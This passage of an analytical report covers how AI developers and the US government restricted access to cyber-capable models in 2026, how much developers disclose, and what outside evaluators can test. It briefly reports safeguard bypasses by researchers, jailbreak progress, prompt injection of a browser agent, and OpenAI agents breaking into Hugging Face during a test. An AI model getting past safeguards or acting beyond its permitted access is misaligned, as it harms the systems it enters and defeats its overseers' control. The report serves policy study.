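Membership also had commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company with Mythos Preview could find flaws that a competitor without it would miss. OpenAI similarly vetted security researchers and organisations before giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

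Anthropic's published reasons did not reliably indicate when the public would get a comparable model. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. Axios noted the change in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but compared the release with Anthropic's position in April, when it had limited Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations. The safeguards may have passed their last tests between 2 June and the release, but outsiders could not have predicted this from what Anthropic had published.

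### The order against foreign users

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on the market, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them. The government issued the order under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials gave no details of their security concern in the order.

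The US order applied to foreign users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order that general shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised companies to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

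Most of what the public knows about the order comes from Anthropic. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, lists the company's statement as its source and marks it as non-official. Anthropic says the government issued the order because of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

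Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the order did not keep any new hacking ability from foreign attackers. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because its product was off the market.

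The government may have worried more about what else people could get out of the model than about those particular flaws. Bypassing a model's safeguards is more serious when that model is the best available at hacking. Before the launch, AISI needed only a short period of testing to make progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would remove the safeguards across a whole range of tasks. Anthropic expected that someone would probably find one eventually.

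Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted officials to do so through a transparent process set out in law, with technical evidence that the developer could see. It also warned that if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

### The return by list

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that these included major companies and government agencies. Anthropic said the organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Many already belonged to Glasswing.

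Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter, described by The Indian Express, that approved companies no longer needed an export licence for employees who were not US citizens, and neither did Anthropic for its own staff. The restrictions stayed in place for other companies. A French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not. This was hard to justify as a judgement about individual foreigners, but easier to justify if officials trusted the approved companies to supervise their own staff.

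Officials said they were concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse the models. They did not publish a list of criteria for choosing organisations. John Coleman, a lawyer for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, objected that "No one knows how these companies are picked" or why the government excluded everyone else. He thought the arrangement gave the government too much power and raised questions about the rule of law. Techzine described the change as a move from an export ban to a system in which the government decides who may use a model.

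Keeping the names of approved users secret can improve security, since attackers could use a public list to learn where to find the model. That does not justify hiding the rules for joining. Without knowing the rules, an electricity company that the government left off the list could not tell whether it had failed a test, officials had overlooked it, or it just had to wait.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so the public version was more restricted than before. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other American organisations and to its international partners, so lifting the controls did not immediately restore every Glasswing member's earlier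 access. Foreign members may still have been able to use the older Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

Computing capacity also limited access to Fable in the same weeks. Before the order, Anthropic had planned to remove the model from its subscription plans on 23 June and charge for further use until it had enough capacity. When the model came back, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it at no extra cost until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 12 July. Subscribers that summer therefore faced a government order for 19 days, safety classifiers before and after it, and a quota unrelated to safety.

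### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that described a milder procedure. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in May, so the idea predates the dispute over Fable.

The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It works as follows:

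1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners who will get early access.

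The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. It concerns cybersecurity, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but no great skill at hacking would not qualify. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether a model belongs on the list. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, but it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A rule based on 100 million affected people would exclude such organisations.

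The government acted before the framework was in place. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was staggering the release at the government's request.

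OpenAI introduced three versions of GPT-5.6 the next day, with Sol as the most capable. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the administration had to approve each customer, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes case-by-case approval on criteria that remained unclear. The difference matters because a company keeps much more control if it tells the government who its customers are than if it has to ask permission.

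The government reportedly wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest way to a wide release, which followed on 9 July.

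OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the order that Anthropic had to follow. OpenAI could probably have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, which likely made the request harder to turn down.

The government's role remained in dispute. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could have new models, while a White House official said that it did not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is consistent with the text of the executive order but harder to reconcile with Lutnick's announcement two weeks earlier that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic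 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI limited access to its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own rules. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that, according to OpenAI, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing the public version to customers on 3 September but kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers.

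OpenAI acknowledged that the limit would prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses. The safeguards could also interrupt people whose work had nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review an action that the system had flagged. A program using the API would stop, so a small company might find an automated overnight task unfinished in the morning.

### From selection to application

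By December, Anthropic had replaced much of its private selection with an application process. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to include Mythos. The program had previously covered only its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
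| Permitted work | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-ins to test a system, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

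An individual needs a paid account and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must prove their legal identity, describe their security work and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A well-known testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either must be at least a year old, employ two testers with professional certificates and supply a reference or an edited sample of its work.

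Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can therefore apply for a Mythos model without knowing anyone at Anthropic, and universities can apply as organisations. Applications opened 182 days after Anthropic first gave the model to selected partners. Open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so by about then a freely downloadable model might have offered independent researchers similar skills.

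The new system still leaves much to Anthropic's judgement. Meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Approved users get fewer blocked answers, but they do not receive the weights or training data, so the programme does little for an academic who wants to study how the model works.

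The US government also kept a formal role. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government, and it moved existing Glasswing members to that tier. A foreign power company that wants to test its own grid with the least restricted version may therefore need American officials to cooperate. Anthropic lists no such condition for Defense Access, which it expects to suit most operators of critical infrastructure.

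Some customers can benefit from Mythos without being able to direct it. In August, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* reported that Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, had begun using Mythos 5 for business customers. This gives more defenders the model's findings while making it harder for an attacker to use the model on someone else's software.

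In late November, Mythos 5.2, the newest version, was still available only to vetted users. On 3 December the US administration met Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to set dates for carrying out a voluntary accord on AI safety. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover outside auditors, board reviews and internal controls, but not how companies choose their customers.

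### Safety policy, state power and commercial interest

The same kind of model reached different people depending on who made the decision.

| Restriction | Who decided | Published criteria | Who went without | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | Damage that an attack on the organisation could do | Everyone outside Glasswing | 63 days, until Fable 5 offered a version with hacking blocked |
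| Fable 5, 12 June | US government for foreigners, Anthropic for everyone else | None | All users | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, 12 June | As for Fable 5; the government then approved a list | Work on critical infrastructure, with no detailed test | All users, then foreign partners and unlisted US organisations | 14 days for listed organisations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None known | All but about 20 organisations | 13 days |
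| Astra's strongest cyber functions, September | OpenAI | A capability threshold for restricting the model | All but a small group of testers | Open-ended |

The stated reasons distinguish the cases fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the danger of misuse when they restricted Mythos Preview and Astra. The government cited national security when it acted in June. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 safe enough for the public, and OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-5.6 widely, so the developers' safety policies can't explain the weeks of access that the public then lost.

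Stated reasons are less helpful for deciding whether a restriction belongs to a policy on catastrophic risk. OpenAI limited Astra because the model had crossed a threshold in its rulebook for severe risks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of much the same skill, but said its own rulebook had not required it. Counting only the restrictions triggered by a rulebook would include Astra and leave out Mythos Preview, even though the danger was similar.

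Comparing developers gives some support to the safety explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI both limited their best hacking models to approved users, while the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of testing. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had similar commercial reasons to restrict access. Axios observed that selective access let them make money from dangerous capabilities while both considered selling shares to the public. Glasswing members were due to pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received once their free credits ran out. Exclusivity can be good for business, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably have sold Mythos Preview more widely.

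The government gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of OpenAI. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by placing it on a national security blacklist. This hostility may explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly, but it can't explain the whole policy. Officials also limited OpenAI's model two weeks later, and the Amazon report gave them a separate reason to act against Fable 5.

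Without safety concerns, Anthropic would probably have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, perhaps with a quota, and OpenAI would probably have included the strongest cyber functions in Astra. Their safety policies hurt defenders who were not on the approved lists, such as a small security firm or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Without the government's intervention, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale to both foreigners and Americans.

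The safety agenda may have contributed indirectly to that intervention. O'Brien reports that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic warned them about Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, blamed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying he had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". A developer that warns a government about its own model gives officials a reason to control the model, but cannot decide how strict those controls will be. If Anthropic had not warned officials, though, they might still have imposed controls later, after someone used such a model in a serious attack.

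Nearly all of these restrictions were a response to hacking that was already possible rather than to long-term risk. Astra is a partial exception. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the model platform Hugging Face during a test for which the company had switched off its production safeguards. OpenAI then designed Astra's protections to prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as misuse by people. AI systems acting outside their developers' control have long been a central concern of people who worry about future systems, and by September this concern had become a practical reason to delay a product and interrupt its users' work.

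## What developers tell the public

People who can't use or examine a model such as Mythos 5 depend mainly on what its developer chooses to publish. Several research groups have tried to measure how much developers disclose. Their results suggest that safety agendas have led companies to publish more about the dangers of their models, but little more about how they build the models or what happens after release.

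### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have scored major AI companies on disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, is the third edition and appears to be the latest. The team asks 100 questions, called indicators, about each company and its flagship model, and gives one point for each sufficient answer.

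- 34 indicators concern inputs, such as the sources of the training data, the pay of the people who produced it, and the energy used in training.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its size, its abilities, its risks and the tests behind the company's claims.
- 36 concern later use, such as how many people use the model, what the company forbids and how it handles misuse.

In spring 2025, the team invited 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven agreed, and each had four to six weeks to do it. The team compiled reports on six other important companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from published material. They also searched with an AI agent, which found information they had missed on about 13 indicators per company.

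Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion. Every company, including those that had refused to take part, received its draft scores and had a week to make a first response. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on 19 indicators, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

This method rewards companies that cooperate. A company that spends weeks with the researchers can point them to an overlooked document or publish something new. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so its latest score may be lower than if it had submitted one again. A high score also doesn't mean a company behaves well, because a developer that reports alarming risks gets the same point as one that reports mild risks.

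### Why the average fell

| Edition | Companies | Average score | How the team gathered information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

The first two editions of the Index used the same 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. In 2024, the companies' reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This was real disclosure, but the Index itself prompted much of the increase.

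For 2025 the researchers kept 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36, and added 55 new ones. Some are harder to meet than before. A company could once earn a point by describing a language model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Others are easier because they cover only the five largest sources of data instead of every source.

The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the overall average would be 49, so they account for almost half of the 17-point fall.

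The team announced its results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and some of the evidence for that decline does not depend on the averages. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies described the stages of training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of invited companies that submitted reports dropped from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Developers probably did become less transparent, but the 17-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much.

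### Whether safety-minded developers disclose more

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the safety and security of frontier AI, is a rough sign that a company has a safety agenda. The Index covers five of the Forum's members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They score between 31 and 46, in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one.

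The five members average 38 points and the eight other companies average 42. Three of those eight account for the whole difference, so it is not good evidence that a safety agenda goes with secrecy. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the Index, while the business software company Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs scored 66. The other five non-members average 21, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, share last place with 14.

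Membership is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more direct measure. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

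Eight companies appear in both indexes. The last column of the table gives their grades for existential safety, the area that covers plans and research for controlling future systems.

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 41 | −6 | C | D |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | C | D+ |
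| DeepSeek | 32 | New | F | F |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D+ | F |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | D− | F |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | F | F |
| xAI | 14 | New | F | F |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Some of this agreement comes from how the institute grades companies, because one of its six areas is information sharing, and its staff acknowledge that they often can't tell bad safety practices from good ones that a company hasn't described. But the three companies that avoided an F for existential safety are also the three most transparent. The teams behind the indexes also have different outlooks. Kapoor and Bommasani, who helped develop the marginal-risk framework for open models, co-wrote the Transparency Index.

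The changes since 2024 also count against the idea that a safety agenda makes companies secretive. Anthropic lost 5 points, while Meta, which had the highest score in 2023, lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. OpenAI's loss of 14 fits the idea better. These changes have the same problem as the averages, because most of the questions are new and both Mistral and Anthropic stopped submitting their own reports.

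Business customers seem to affect disclosure more than safety does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68 points, more than twice the average of those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on the model's legal and technical risks, so it has more reason to ask where the training data came from than a person who wants help with an email. IBM and Writer also had less to protect, since each reported spending roughly $10 million or less on its model, a small sum for a frontier developer.

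Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee transparency. The five developers with open weights average 50 points, against 35 for the eight without, but AI21 Labs and IBM raise the open group's average considerably. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more widely used, average about 30.

Anthropic's score shows that a developer with a strong safety agenda can disclose more than most of its direct competitors, and IBM's shows that a company can answer almost every question and stay in business. But a sample of thirteen companies is too small to separate the effect of a safety agenda from those of size, nationality and type of customer. The researchers also chose the companies for their prominence, and the scores cover models current in spring 2025, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3.

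### What safety agendas have made public

Scores differ widely between subjects, which a total score does not show. The next table shows the share of available points that six companies earned on some subjects.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Meta | xAI | IBM | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 37% |
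| How the company got its data | 25% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| Size and content of the data | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Computing and energy | 0% | 0% | 44% | 22% | 11% | 100% | 26% |
| Amount and kinds of use | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 25% |
| Effects on users and the economy | 29% | 14% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 86% | 29% |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored about twice the average on risks and safeguards, but zero on computing and on the size and content of their data. DeepSeek scored well above average on computing and below average on risks. This is roughly the pattern to expect if a safety agenda makes a company say more about risks but doesn't affect what else it discloses.

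Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about danger appears in system cards. Anthropic published one even for Mythos Preview, which it was not selling to the public. Commercial motives do not easily explain these disclosures. Twelve of the 13 companies publish test results on what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) test for risks before release and publish the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a risk could expose a company to lawsuits. A company may still gain from a frightening report, since a model that can break into an operating system sounds like a powerful product. Critics made a similar complaint about GPT-2.

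Readers of a system card usually have to take its results on trust. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, and no company did the same for tests of its safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability being tested. The cards can also leave out basic facts about the model. OpenAI and Google, for example, earned no points for disclosing information such as their models' size, structure and any models they derive from.

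Safety agendas have also produced safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had published one by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic goes further by publishing risk reports, which assess the danger from its models, and its framework provides for outside review of these reports.

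The institute's reviewers found that the frameworks rarely contain numbers from which the public could tell when a developer has to act. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Publication allowed outsiders to compare the old text with the new and notice the retreat, but it did not make the companies keep their promises.

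Information sharing was still the leaders' best area, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic earned credit for publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) and its description of how its models should behave. But the grade partly measures agreement with the institute's own concerns, because a company could also gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

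Developers publish much less about the social effects of their models. No company in the Transparency Index gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic did better than most by analysing a million consumer conversations and publishing research on the kinds of work people do with Claude. Such information would help an economist studying jobs or a regulator looking for harm to children, but a framework aimed at bioweapons and loss of control gives developers little reason to collect it.

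### Products built on other companies' models

A system card describes a model, but people increasingly use agents, products that can carry out a series of actions such as booking a flight or editing files. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They searched public documents, websites and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each agent, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on four of the 30.

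Eight of the 45 items concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety items. Just four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The gap matters because almost all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These developers may have tested their models thoroughly, but the company that builds an agent decides what the agent can do without asking. Perplexity's Comet, for instance, is a web browser that acts for its user with very little supervision. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of Comet, although security researchers had shown that it could take commands from text hidden in a web page.

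Information was missing on 66% of the safety items for business agents, compared with 44% for chat products. This seems to contradict the Transparency Index, in which companies that serve businesses did best, but the two samples contain mostly different companies and the questions differ too. Business customers ask about data protection and recognised security standards, and suppliers of business agents tend to answer. Companies with a safety agenda are more likely to publish tests for misuse or dangerous behaviour. A product whose developer has neither questions from business customers nor a safety agenda to respond to may come with almost no information.

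### The reasons developers give for secrecy

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI gave an unusually direct reason, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It also attached a system card that described dangers its testers had found. The document therefore gave a full account of risks but withheld information about inputs, the same contrast that the Transparency Index measured two years later.

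OpenAI did not say in the report whether competition or safety was the more important reason. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become as important as models grew more powerful. Since citing safety makes a developer look better, his answer is fairly good evidence that OpenAI would have kept most of these details secret even without safety concerns.

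Other companies' behaviour likewise suggests that safety concerns don't fully explain secrecy. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero for disclosing inputs, and neither is known for a focus on catastrophic risk. Wan and colleagues also cite copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle, and competition over computing power.

The hiding of models' reasoning is harder to classify. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through a problem in writing before it answered. Users saw a summary, and OpenAI kept the original text to itself. It mentioned user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons, along with a safety argument about monitoring:

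1. A developer may be able to detect bad intentions by reading a model's reasoning.
2. This works only if the model writes freely. If the developer trains it to make its reasoning presentable, it may learn to leave the revealing parts out.
3. Reasoning that nobody has cleaned up may contain things that a company would not want to show its users.
4. The developer should therefore leave the reasoning alone and keep it private.

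The first two steps are a good reason not to train a model to tidy up its reasoning, but they don't require the developer to hide the text, which it could show to users with a warning. DeepSeek let users read the reasoning of its R1 model, and anyone who runs R1's weights can see it. In the AI Agent Index, 10 of the 30 agents showed detailed records of their actions, including their reasoning, and another six showed summaries. The decision to hide the text depends on the third step, which concerns embarrassment and product quality more than catastrophe.

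The commercial reason for hiding reasoning text, fear of distillation, is easier to verify, since DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of smaller models by training them on R1's text. Distillation is also a safety concern, because a distilled model may have the original's skills without its safeguards. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considers reasoning text an untrustworthy guide to what a model is doing. If that is right, outside researchers lose less when a company hides the text, but the company also has a weaker safety case for preserving it.

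### Which secrets could help an attacker

A developer that withholds information for safety reasons should identify who could use it to do harm. The table shows how this test applies to several kinds of information that most developers in the Transparency Index withhold.

| Information | Companies that disclose it, of 13 | Likely use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water used in training | 2 | None |
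| Cost of building the model | 2 | None |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | None |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 | None, if they identify nobody |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 | Very little |
| Detailed structure of the model | 5 | Little to an individual, more to a rival developer or a government |
| Materials for repeating risk tests | 1 | Some, if the tests involve weapons or hacking |
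| Materials for repeating tests of safeguards | 0 | Possibly a lot |

Secrecy about the first five items is hard to defend on safety grounds. Water use figures, for example, would not help a terrorist. Competitors might use energy figures to estimate the scale of a training run, and authors might use a list of sources to sue, but those are commercial and legal concerns. Data sources are a partial exception, because someone who knows exactly which websites a developer collects text from could plant misleading text on them. A developer could reduce that risk by naming only broad categories or by publishing the list after training.

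The case for secrecy is stronger for a model's structure and training methods. A person who wants to make a weapon can't do much with a description of a frontier model, since building the model takes very expensive computing power, but a rival developer could use the description to catch up. People who share Bostrom's worry about a race between developers therefore have a safety reason for wanting these details kept private, which coincides with the developer's commercial interest. The secrecy may not achieve much, because all five companies that describe their models' structure in detail also publish the weights, and the best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months.

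Tests of safeguards are the most sensitive to publish, because a full set of the prompts that got past a model's filters would show people how to misuse it. A developer can avoid this by publishing the success rate and withholding the prompts, yet only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any measurement of how well their safeguards worked. A bad result might show criminals which product to try first, but it would also warn customers, so companies have a reason to withhold it even if no criminal would read it.

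Eight of the 13 developers describe how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. Wan and colleagues judge that a company can meet the Index's standard on this point with little or no loss of security. Developers can share details that would be dangerous to publish, such as working attack prompts or the exact questions in a bioweapons test, with outside evaluators in confidence.

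## How deeply outside evaluators can examine a model

Outside evaluators test a model or check its developer's safety claims without being on the developer's staff. They include AISI and two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, which study whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. Developers have usually given these groups a few days or weeks before release to send requests to a model and read its answers. Sometimes the evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning.

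### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the evaluator chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the evaluator also sees some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token.
- **White-box:** the evaluator can see and alter the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and can fine-tune it.
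- **Outside-the-box:** the evaluator sees information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

Black-box access is often enough to show that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a practice network when asked, the evaluator doesn't need to inspect the weights to know it can. A failure is harder to interpret because an evaluator who sees only the output often can't tell what caused it. The model may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have worded the task badly or supplied poor tools. Safety training may also have made the model refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer.

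More access lets evaluators rule out some of these explanations, for example by testing the model with its filters switched off. Fine-tuning helps with refusals, because safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. This matters most for models that users will be able to fine-tune themselves.

Internal data can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. The auditor can query the model and compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but can test only a tiny fraction of possible conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's activations differ depending on the user's politics. If the auditor finds no difference, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to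 users' politics. This is stronger evidence than a sample of answers that show no pandering, though the auditor's method might be too weak to detect a difference. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

Most of the experimental support for white-box testing comes from models with public weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite experiments on open models in which tests with internal access found harmful behaviour that querying had missed. They found no case of outside evaluators trying full white-box testing on a closed model. A well-equipped university can therefore examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than outside specialists have been able to examine stronger closed models.

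*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. The same test works on models with very different designs, the results reflect how the system would behave in use, and the testing carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than black-box access.

Outside-the-box information can help evaluators decide where to look. If they know which tests the developer has already run, they can focus on others. If they know that the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, they can check for that group's biases. Evaluators with access to the data can also find problems in it. Outside researchers found child abuse material that earlier users had overlooked in widely used training datasets, which was possible only because the datasets were available.

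### How a test can miss a capability

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that an evaluator sees no success in *n* attempts is 0.95ⁿ. That chance is about 36% with 20 attempts and about 0.004% with 200, though rarer successes would take more attempts to detect.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of no success in 20 attempts | In 200 attempts | In 2,000 attempts |
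|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
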